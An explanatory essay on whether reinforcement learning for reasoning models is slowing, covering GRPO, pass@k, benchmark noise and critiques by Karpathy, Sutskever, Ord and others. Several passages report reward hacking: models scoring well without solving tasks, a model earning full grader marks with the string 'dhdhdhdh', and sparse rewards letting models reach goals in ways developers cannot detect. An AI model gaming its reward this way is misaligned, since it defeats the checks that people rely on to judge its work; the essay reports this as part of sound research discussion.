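# Is progress in reinforcement learning for reasoning models slowing? Telling engineering gains from new paradigms

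## How reasoning models are trained, and four things that could be slowing

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Much of the progress in language models since then has come from RL, and researchers disagree about whether this progress is slowing. They also use "slowing" to mean several different things, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

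### Pretraining and its loss

RL follows pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The average loss over text that the network has not trained on is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model.

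Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured it on held-out Python code for different sizes of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Loss was proportional to the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) raised to the power −0.13, so each tenfold increase in parameters on that curve cuts the loss by about a quarter. Developers can use regularities like this one to plan large pretraining runs, and people who ask whether RL "scales" usually have them in mind.

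### One step of reinforcement learning

RL on reasoning needs problems and a way to grade the answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a program. Nathan Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives a simple example in which the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, the program runs tests. The older method, RL from human feedback, scores answers with a second neural network that has learned human preferences.

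The best-documented example of RLVR at scale is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company avoided neural graders on reasoning tasks because, in long runs, models find ways to score well without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Rule-based grading also limits which problems can be used for training. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check whether a proof was correct.

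DeepSeek's update rule is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a problem $q$, the model samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, which expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

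The training software then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $o_i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. $J$ increases when $\rho_i$ rises for an answer with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip removes the incentive to move any answer's probability too far in one step. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

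Suppose the model samples four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the correct answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that Sebastian Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, uses in his walk-through, the upward push stops once the correct answer has become 20% more likely. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

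If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one answer in 16 is right, that answer's advantage is +3.87, more than twice the figure for one in four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias in the method, since dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. According to Lambert, developers commonly keep only problems that the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time, and some also discard the all-right and all-wrong groups and refill the batch. As a model improves, problems move out of that range, so a long run needs a continuing supply of harder ones.

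GRPO was attractive mainly because it needs less memory and computation than the earlier standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network about the same size as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

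### Chain of thought and what it costs

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by RL alone, using a grader that checked the final answer and the format but did not reward length. The model's responses still grew longer throughout the run, eventually reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem.

Selection probably explains most of this. Among 16 attempts at a hard problem, the ones that check a step or abandon a bad approach are more likely to end correctly. The update then reinforces those moves along with the answers that contain them, and the moves make answers longer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes more reflection and exploration of alternatives as training went on, with a sudden rise at one point in the use of the word "wait". After about 8,200 of the run's 10,400 steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit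 from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped.

Some of the growth in response length may be an unintended effect of the training formula. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong 1,000-token answer. *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying and correcting a bias towards longer responses.

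The extra tokens cost money whether or not they are useful. A language model generates tokens one at a time, and each one takes a pass through the network, so an answer ten times as long needs at least about ten times the inference compute (the computation spent each time someone uses the model). In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI reasoning researcher Noam Brown says that o1 works for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Training also becomes more expensive, because every RL step has to generate answers before it can grade them. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, generation took 5 to 14 times as much compute as the model updates.

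### Measuring the result

Developers usually report accuracy as pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues: draw $n \geq k$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.44 for pass@2, and on average it comes out too low.

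The two measures can differ widely. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher rate is useful only with a way to pick out the correct sample, which a programmer with a test suite has but most users don't.

Pass@k also matters for training, because GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all fail. Chen and colleagues show a problem that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.005. A group of 16 answers to such a problem would contain a success only about 8% of the time.

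Two broader measures track capability across models and years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so a model scores higher if it does well on harder tests. The units are arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150), but changes in the trend's slope indicate whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

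The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which are mostly software work.

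### How o1 and R1 made this training central

RL was already routine in building chatbots before 2024, but published attempts to use it for reasoning had been underwhelming. *T1* (2025) cites three earlier studies that suggested only modest gains on complex reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024 changed expectations. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, against 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. It also showed accuracy rising steadily with both RL compute and inference compute, each plotted on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI did not disclose its RL algorithm.

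DeepSeek published a working training method four months later, on 20 January 2025. It trained R1-Zero from its base model using rule-based rewards and no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's pass@1 on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For R1, DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning and RL, largely to make the output readable and the model more useful outside mathematics and code.

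GRPO was nearly a year old by then, but it was now being used at a much larger scale. *DeepSeekMath* had applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and could write answers at least 32 times as long. Lambert adds that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became viable with base models from about 2024, which suggests that the method needed better pretraining.

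The Chinese company Moonshot AI described its Kimi 1.5 model in the same week as R1, and the Open-Reasoner-Zero project published code and data for a similar run in February 2025. By December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 model was reasoning while using tools, and developers were applying RL to long software tasks as well as contest problems.

### Four meanings of "slowing"

"RL is slowing" can mean that spending on RL compute is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written when reasoning models were less than a year old, notes that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. That pace was possible because RL had started small. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL stage cost about 20% as much as pretraining its base model, assuming the run generated some 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's published step counts and length limits imply at most about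 0.2 trillion for R1-Zero, so the true share may have been lower. Once RL takes up much of a developer's largest training runs, its compute can grow no faster than total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. This kind of slowdown is nearly inevitable, and it would happen even if RL were still working well.

A different claim is that each added unit of compute adds less to performance. OpenAI's charts are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Going from $100 million to $1 billion therefore gains no more than going from $1 million to $10 million did. Nobody disputes that returns per dollar diminish from the start in this way. The disagreement is over whether the gain from each tenfold increase is itself shrinking, so that a fitted scaling curve bends towards a ceiling.

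The claim that researchers are producing fewer useful new ideas is the hardest to measure, because nobody keeps a count of ideas that work. The history is also inconclusive. According to Lambert, the key ideas behind RLVR predate o1 and R1, which scaled them up in simpler form. He also says that many of the lasting technical fixes appeared within months of R1 but took a lot of tinkering to settle.

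The last claim is that the models' capabilities are improving more slowly, which would show up as a flatter ECI trend or a longer doubling time for the time horizon. This is the slowdown users would notice. For a forecaster, the other three matter mostly as possible causes of it.

An invented example shows how some of these can slow while others do not. Suppose every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points to an index, and compute grows tenfold in one year but only fourfold the next. The index gains 10 points in the first year and about 6 in the second. Compute growth and capability growth have both slowed, but the return on a tenfold increase is unchanged. Now suppose engineers also remove enough waste in the second year that each unit of compute achieves as much as 2.5 units did before. Four times 2.5 is ten, so the index gains 10 points again and capability growth has not slowed.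 If the savings came from bug fixes and better-chosen problems, this could happen in a year without any new ideas. Alternatively, compute might grow a hundredfold while each tenfold increase adds only 5 points. Returns would have halved, but the index would still gain 10 points.

People who forecast AI progress do infer one kind of slowdown from another, and each inference needs its own argument. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Epoch AI thought a slowdown was possible for the same reason, but said that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after growth in compute slowed.

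Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look better than they are, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate also covers the models as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the gain from RL.

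## The view that the main research ideas are used up and something new is needed

Hardly any named researcher has claimed in print that the field has tried every important idea in RL for language models. Many more say that current methods will keep improving models for a while, but that human-level AI will require at least one idea nobody has yet made work. Commentators sometimes treat this milder claim as the stronger one.

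The nearest thing to a claim that the main ideas are used up is an April 2026 blog post, *Problems not yet solved*. After reading much of the literature, its author remarked that every week seems to bring a new method "slightly better than GRPO", and asked what else there was to do. The rest of the post lists open problems, including rewards for long tasks, real exploration and models that keep learning after release. The complaint is only that so much research focuses on the update rule.

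The AI researcher Shunyu Yao had made a similar observation a year earlier, but much more optimistically. In *The Second Half*, he wrote that RL finally generalises and that researchers have a working recipe for a wide range of tasks. Because that recipe works, he argued, deciding what to train for and how to measure it now matters more than inventing training methods.

The best-known critics want something new but don't say that the old ideas have stopped producing gains. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that RL is "terrible" but that everything before it was much worse. He expected progress to need "three or four or five more" major changes to the algorithms. A month later, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe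 Superintelligence, predicted to Patel that current work would "go some distance and then peter out". He said that there were now more companies than ideas, and that he had ideas of his own but wasn't free to discuss them.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1, left OpenAI in January 2026 and told the podcast Core Memory that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk research there. According to The Decoder, he also said that the major companies were building nearly identical technology and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require continual learning, though he thought AGI was possible by 2029. By December 2025, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* had reported rising doubt among researchers that RL could lead to AGI. A person can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect several more years of good results from them.

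### What researchers have tried

The update rule has attracted the most papers. In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) listed eight recent algorithms that built on DeepSeek's recipe in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Typical proposals change how advantages are normalised, where they are clipped, or how long answers are weighted. The gains over much simpler methods have been modest. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that rejection sampling, in which the model samples many answers and trains only on the correct ones, performed nearly as well as GRPO. GRPO's main advantage came from discarding problems on which every answer was wrong, and its normalisation of rewards contributed little.

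*JustRL* is further evidence that simple training methods can work well. It describes two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with a single recipe and fixed settings. They averaged 54.5% and 64.3% on nine mathematics benchmarks, matching the best models of their size with half the compute of more elaborate pipelines. Some of the refinements in the literature may therefore solve problems that a stable, longer run doesn't have. In the larger ScaleRL experiments, most common changes to the algorithm affected how fast a model learned more than how well it eventually performed.

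Simple recipes also have limits. In a 2026 follow-up to *JustRL*, the MiniCPM RL Team saw accuracy on the 2025 AIME rise from about 61% to 74% in 150 training steps and then stay there until step 400. In 55 to 70% of the groups of answers, the answers were either all right or all wrong, so the model learned nothing from them, and the team had to generate two or three groups for every one it could use. The team responded by trying to bring back a critic, the second network that GRPO had removed.

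Before o1, step-by-step rewards looked like the most promising route. They come from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution so that the model gets feedback before it reaches an answer. DeepSeek tried this for R1 but gave it up because steps are hard to define, checking whether they are correct is harder still, and the model can easily exploit the scorer, a problem known as reward hacking. Grading only the final answer prevailed instead. By December 2025, however, process rewards were popular again, according to TechTalks' *What is next in reinforcement learning for LLMs?*, because long tasks with tools otherwise give so little feedback. Machine Learning at Scale's *The RL Training Recipe* summarises a Carnegie Mellon paper in which process rewards reduced reward hacking.

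Using a language model as the grader would allow RL on tasks that no program can check, such as writing essays. Karpathy described to Patel how one such run went wrong. The reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, which suggested that the model was solving every math problem, but its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". No such string had appeared in the grader's training data, and the grader gave it full marks. Developers can add each such case to the training data, but the retrained grader will still give high marks to other bad answers. Karpathy thought that a run might last 10 or 20 steps before the model found one, but not 100 or 1,000. More recent work uses RL to train the grader to reason before it judges, then rewards the model according to the grader's comparisons between answers. Such a grader is harder to fool, but nobody has shown that this method eliminates the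 problem.

Exploration, in RL, means deliberately trying things that don't yet look best. Older systems did this by, for example, rewarding curiosity about unfamiliar situations. RLVR mostly just samples from the model as it stands. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers had less need to make language models explore because a model trained on so much human text starts with sensible guesses. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard RL textbook, so they have an obvious attachment to the older methods. Still, it would be odd to call exploration exhausted as a research idea when most language-model developers have skipped it.

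Selecting training problems has helped more reliably. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, RL produced real gains only on tasks that were difficult for the model but not hopeless. Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO's advantage came mainly from discarding problems. The order of the problems seems to matter less, because *JustRL* did well without a planned progression from easy to hard.

Search has had the most uneven results. In games such as Go, a program can explore a tree of possible moves and train on what it finds. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search over partial solutions for R1 but couldn't get the model to keep improving, because text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. Search works much better where a machine can check each result. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred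 million more by working with a proof checker. The AI researcher Ross Taylor pointed Lambert to another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Taylor argued that the future isn't only RL, because there are other productive ways to use inference compute.

### How much of the published progress was noise

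A stronger reason to doubt the many RL papers is that much of the improvement they report may not be real. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models on standard mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. They reported a standard deviation in pass@1 of 5 to 15 percentage points. The tests are also small. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

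Their figures for one model show how easily a false discovery can arise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs averaged 28.7% on that contest, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If the noise is roughly normal, the difference between two single runs of this model has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, and the second run will beat the first by at least 5 points nearly a quarter of the time. A team that tests five modifications that have no effect, running each once, and reports only the best result can expect to report a gain of about 5.6 points.

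Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster moved it by up to 8. A low limit on answer length cuts off models that were about to finish. A researcher who is careless with the baseline can therefore make almost any new method look good.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under one set-up, with ten seeds on the small contests. Most of the models trained with RL from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no meaningful improvement over it. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but its three models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the starting model. FastCuRL beat the starting model by 7.6 points on the 2024 contest but by only 4.7 on the 2025 one, possibly because it overfit to the older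 questions. DeepScaleR was the exception, leading by 8.3 and 8.0 points.

RL did better when it started from a base model. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 64.3% to 79.4% on 500 problems, a gain much larger than the noise. But Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the only RL model to beat an instruction-tuned version by a wide margin, which it did on five of the six tests.

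Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, is more mature than RL. That may be true for a small laboratory choosing how to improve a small model. But the conclusion is weaker evidence against RL than it seems, because several of the successful fine-tuned models learned from solutions written by R1, which had acquired its skill through RL on a scale that academic groups can't afford.

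In 2026, Lambert made a related judgement, calling 2025 largely a set-up year in which the environments were so simple that insignificant changes to an algorithm could look more valuable than they were. Both findings count against the claim that researchers made steady progress on algorithms in 2025, and equally against the claim that they have exhausted the possibilities. An experiment that can't distinguish a worthless change from a 5-point improvement also can't rule out an idea that adds 3 points, or one that helps only on harder tasks.

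### One reward for hours of work

Karpathy's main objection to RL is that the model learns from only a single score at the end, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". It is hard to work out from that score which of many actions deserve credit for the result, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose a model spends three hours looking for a fault in a large program and writes a million tokens, after which a test suite returns 1 or 0. If one of four attempts succeeds, GRPO gives every token in that attempt an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the other three an advantage of −0.58. The successful attempt may have wasted its first hour on a mistaken repair, which the update reinforces as strongly as the later discovery of the real fault. The update also makes a correct diagnosis less likely if it came in an attempt that failed only because the model broke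 an unrelated file in the last few minutes.

These errors cancel over enough attempts, since good habits turn up more often in successes than in failures, but the number of attempts needed is large. Suppose a useful habit, such as running the existing tests before editing anything, raises the success rate from 25% to 30%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 640 attempts with the habit and 640 without it. That comes to about 6 million tokens for contest problems at 5,000 tokens per attempt, and nearly 1.3 billion for the three-hour task. The model also has many habits to learn about, not just one. GRPO doesn't run a separate test for each habit, but the same noise affects its updates.

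The classic remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of how likely the model is to succeed from its current state, updated during the attempt. Say the estimate starts at 25%, drops to 15% during the mistaken repair, rises to 80% when the model finds the fault and reaches 100% when the tests pass. Each stretch of work gets credit for the change it caused, so the hour wasted on the mistaken repair gets −10 points, the discovery gets +65 and finishing gets +20. The credits add up to 75 points, the difference between the result and the original estimate, but each stretch now gets roughly the credit it deserves.

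Value functions only help if their estimates are good. Patel told Sutskever that DeepSeek had found it hard to predict success from a half-finished solution, since a model often pursues a wrong idea and then recovers. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected value functions to come into use. But he conceded that anything a developer can do with a value function is possible without one, only more slowly. Value functions are the most obvious fix for Karpathy's complaint, but by Sutskever's account they would make RL faster without fixing the problem he considers fundamental, which is that models generalise much worse than people.

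Long tasks can also make training data outdated. During a three-hour attempt, the training software may update the model many times, so the attempt reflects choices that the current model would no longer make. The standard algorithms are designed for attempts that come from the current model. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (June 2025), Lambert names this problem and credit assignment as the two bottlenecks to training on longer tasks. He adds that sparse rewards give a model more room to reach its goal in ways that developers would struggle to detect.

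### The call for a new paradigm

Lambert's essay separates three projects often lumped together as "scaling RL". One is to continue as before with more data and more domains, using 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. He expected this to continue and to bring more frequent model releases. Another is to train on tasks such as scientific experiments, which take 1 million to 100 million tokens and give feedback only after hours or days. He was slightly pessimistic about this. Such tasks reminded him of complex robotics, where training a whole system by RL from start to finish isn't the leading method, and they allow far fewer of the repeated, parallel tries that RL depends on.

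His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that can generate millions of tokens while it compiles a report. OpenAI said it had trained the agent on browsing and programming tasks with the same methods as o1. Lambert thought RL had made the model more reliable at the individual parts of the job, and that prompting and longer running time accounted for the rest. If so, long tasks had become possible without anyone solving credit assignment across a million tokens.

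The remaining project is continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it gains experience in use. Developers now finish training a model and then serve it unchanged. They may start releasing updated versions from a long RL run every few weeks, but Lambert doesn't count that as continual learning, because the model still wouldn't learn from its own failures in use. He thought real continual learning would take an unpredictable scientific breakthrough. Tworek considers this capability essential.

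Sutskever describes the same need as a change of era. He says researchers tinkered from 2012 to 2020, then spent five years scaling up a recipe that reliably worked. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and it "sucked out all the air in the room". Now that computers are so large, he doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He thinks the problem is that models generalise poorly. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He says a student who does well after only 100 hours of practice will probably have a better career. He suspects that developers also choose RL tasks with published benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in ordinary work.

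He gave little evidence that a different principle is within reach, except that people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Silver and Sutton want more RL, though they are sometimes grouped with these critics. They argue that a system that learns from human examples and human judgement can't get beyond what people already know, because raters won't reward a strategy they fail to appreciate. They propose agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream and take their rewards from measurable consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. The agents would also build a world model to predict the results of their actions, and use it to plan.

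Most of this would be new to language models but not to RL. Silver and Sutton say that developers bypassed value functions, exploration, world models and methods for dividing long tasks into parts, all of which researchers have studied for decades. They also think that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. Their argument applies most directly to training on human preferences. Part of it doesn't apply to RLVR, because a solution can pass a test suite even if a human would have rejected the approach. For goals that are harder to measure, they suggest a neural network that combines many signals into one reward according to what the user wants. A model could exploit such a network just as Karpathy's model exploited its grader. Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback could correct the reward over time, but accept that this is not a guarantee.

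### Little testing on hard tasks

The best reply to the claim that the main ideas are used up is that researchers have explored most of them only on easy tasks, with small models and little compute. Nearly all the models in the re-evaluation had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and they were answering contest questions. Step-by-step rewards and critics make training more expensive and complex, and they can improve little on short problems with checkable answers. They should help most on three-hour tasks, but few academic groups can afford to train on tasks that long.

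RL for reasoning also looked disappointing until OpenAI announced o1, and a literature review in early 2024 could reasonably have dismissed it. Lambert describes o1 as the result of pushing 10 or 100 times harder on chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers already considered promising. A shortage of new ideas in published papers is therefore poor evidence that no large advance is coming, especially since the leading companies publish so little. Karpathy had the same reservation. He said he had seen no convincing large-scale demonstration of a model learning by reviewing its own work, but that the labs were too closed for outsiders to know.

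Lambert has become more hopeful about academic research. In the same 2026 note in which he criticised the previous year's work, he said researchers were moving on to tool use, automatic generation of training environments, and the question of whether skills carry over between many kinds of task. He expected this work to be much more fun to study and integrate than "another algorithm to increase AIME".

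Karpathy's tone changed too. He had said that coding agents weren't much use for his own, more unusual project, but six months later Willison (April 2026) quoted him as saying that models had made "dramatic strides" in programming, where an agent could now spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base. He attributed this to the clear reward that tests supply and to companies' concentration on programming, which business customers pay for. He hadn't withdrawn his criticism of learning from a final score, and he still contrasted programming with writing, where quality is much harder to judge. But the method he had called terrible had kept producing large gains in programming, the domain that suits it best, without the new algorithms he thought it needed.

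## The view that added RL compute now buys little

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that RL could keep improving models and still become too expensive to scale up much further. He accepts that RL has produced large gains, but argues that it needs enormous increases in compute to produce them, and that developers could afford those increases only because RL used so little compute at first. He also argues that most of the benefit comes through longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

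### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord begins with OpenAI's two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the logarithmic compute axes, and Ord read each axis as covering a hundredfold range. A revised version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), includes a copy of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms his reading.

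Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with inference compute but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. A tenfold increase therefore adds 30 points for inference compute and about 16.5 for RL compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). In general, multiplying RL compute by $R$ raises accuracy about as much as multiplying inference compute by $\sqrt{R}$, so ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times as many tokens.

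The figure of 10,000 is rounded, but OpenAI's own charts do support a figure in the thousands. A straight line through the percentages gives 60/16.5, or 3.6 tenfold increases, about 4,300 times the compute. An S-shaped curve is more realistic because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a logistic curve through the same points gives about 11,000. Ord checked his reading against a chart from the launch of o3, which covers four tenfold increases in RL compute across o1 and o3 and shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%. With that chart, the straight line gives about 7,400 and the logistic curve about 4,500.

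Ord's other checks are weaker. o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the square-root rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute, but o3 may have improved on o1 in other ways too. GPT-5 matches o3's scores on a software test and a science test, also with about a third of the tokens. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

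In February 2026, Epoch AI argued in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the evidence was thin. It objected to reading slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, though the relabelled chart supplies the numbers. Its stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm and the training tasks. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was a small part of the total cost, so the company had little reason to use the compute efficiently. Epoch AI cites the ScaleRL experiments, in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's curve would make RL compute as productive as inference compute on Ord's measure, reducing his figure of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI thinks better tasks and algorithms have probably steepened the curve since o3, but it has no measurement from a recent frontier model to confirm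 this.

### At most one bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from added RL compute. He compares how much information, measured in bits, a model can receive per token in pretraining and in RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

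Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11. Late in pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits because the model can largely predict it from the preceding text. Ord checks the last figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumes a trillion parameters that can together store about 30 trillion bits, and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token.

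In RL with pass-or-fail grading, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability $p$, a grade carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.81 when it is one quarter, 0.34 when it is one in 16 and 0.08 when it is one in 100. It never exceeds 1, however long the attempt.

If a model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and half succeed, the grades supply at most 1,000 bits of information. Pretraining on 10 million tokens would supply about 30 million bits, or 30,000 times as much. Ord guesses that the hardest software tasks o3 could complete took about a million tokens each. At that length, the ratio rises to 3 million.

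These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord says they may matter less than they seem to. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit, and much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

A July 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, takes this last point further. Its author at first accepted Ord's reasoning but was puzzled that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. The post speculates that this is because every bit from a grade concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining concerns something else. It still grants that RL receives very few bits and so can only teach a model things it can nearly do already. Developers therefore often add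 "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on text that resembles the RL tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to work.

The post also says that RL beats imitation of the model's own successful answers, even though imitation gives a training signal at every token. This is weaker support than it looks, because Xiong and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal in their tests on small models. The model also wrote those answers itself, so in both methods the only new information comes from the grades.

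The information argument also has a problem explaining OpenAI's charts. If RL supplied a ten-thousandth as much information per token throughout training, its curve would be four orders of magnitude further to the right on a logarithmic axis but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the information per token fell as training went on.

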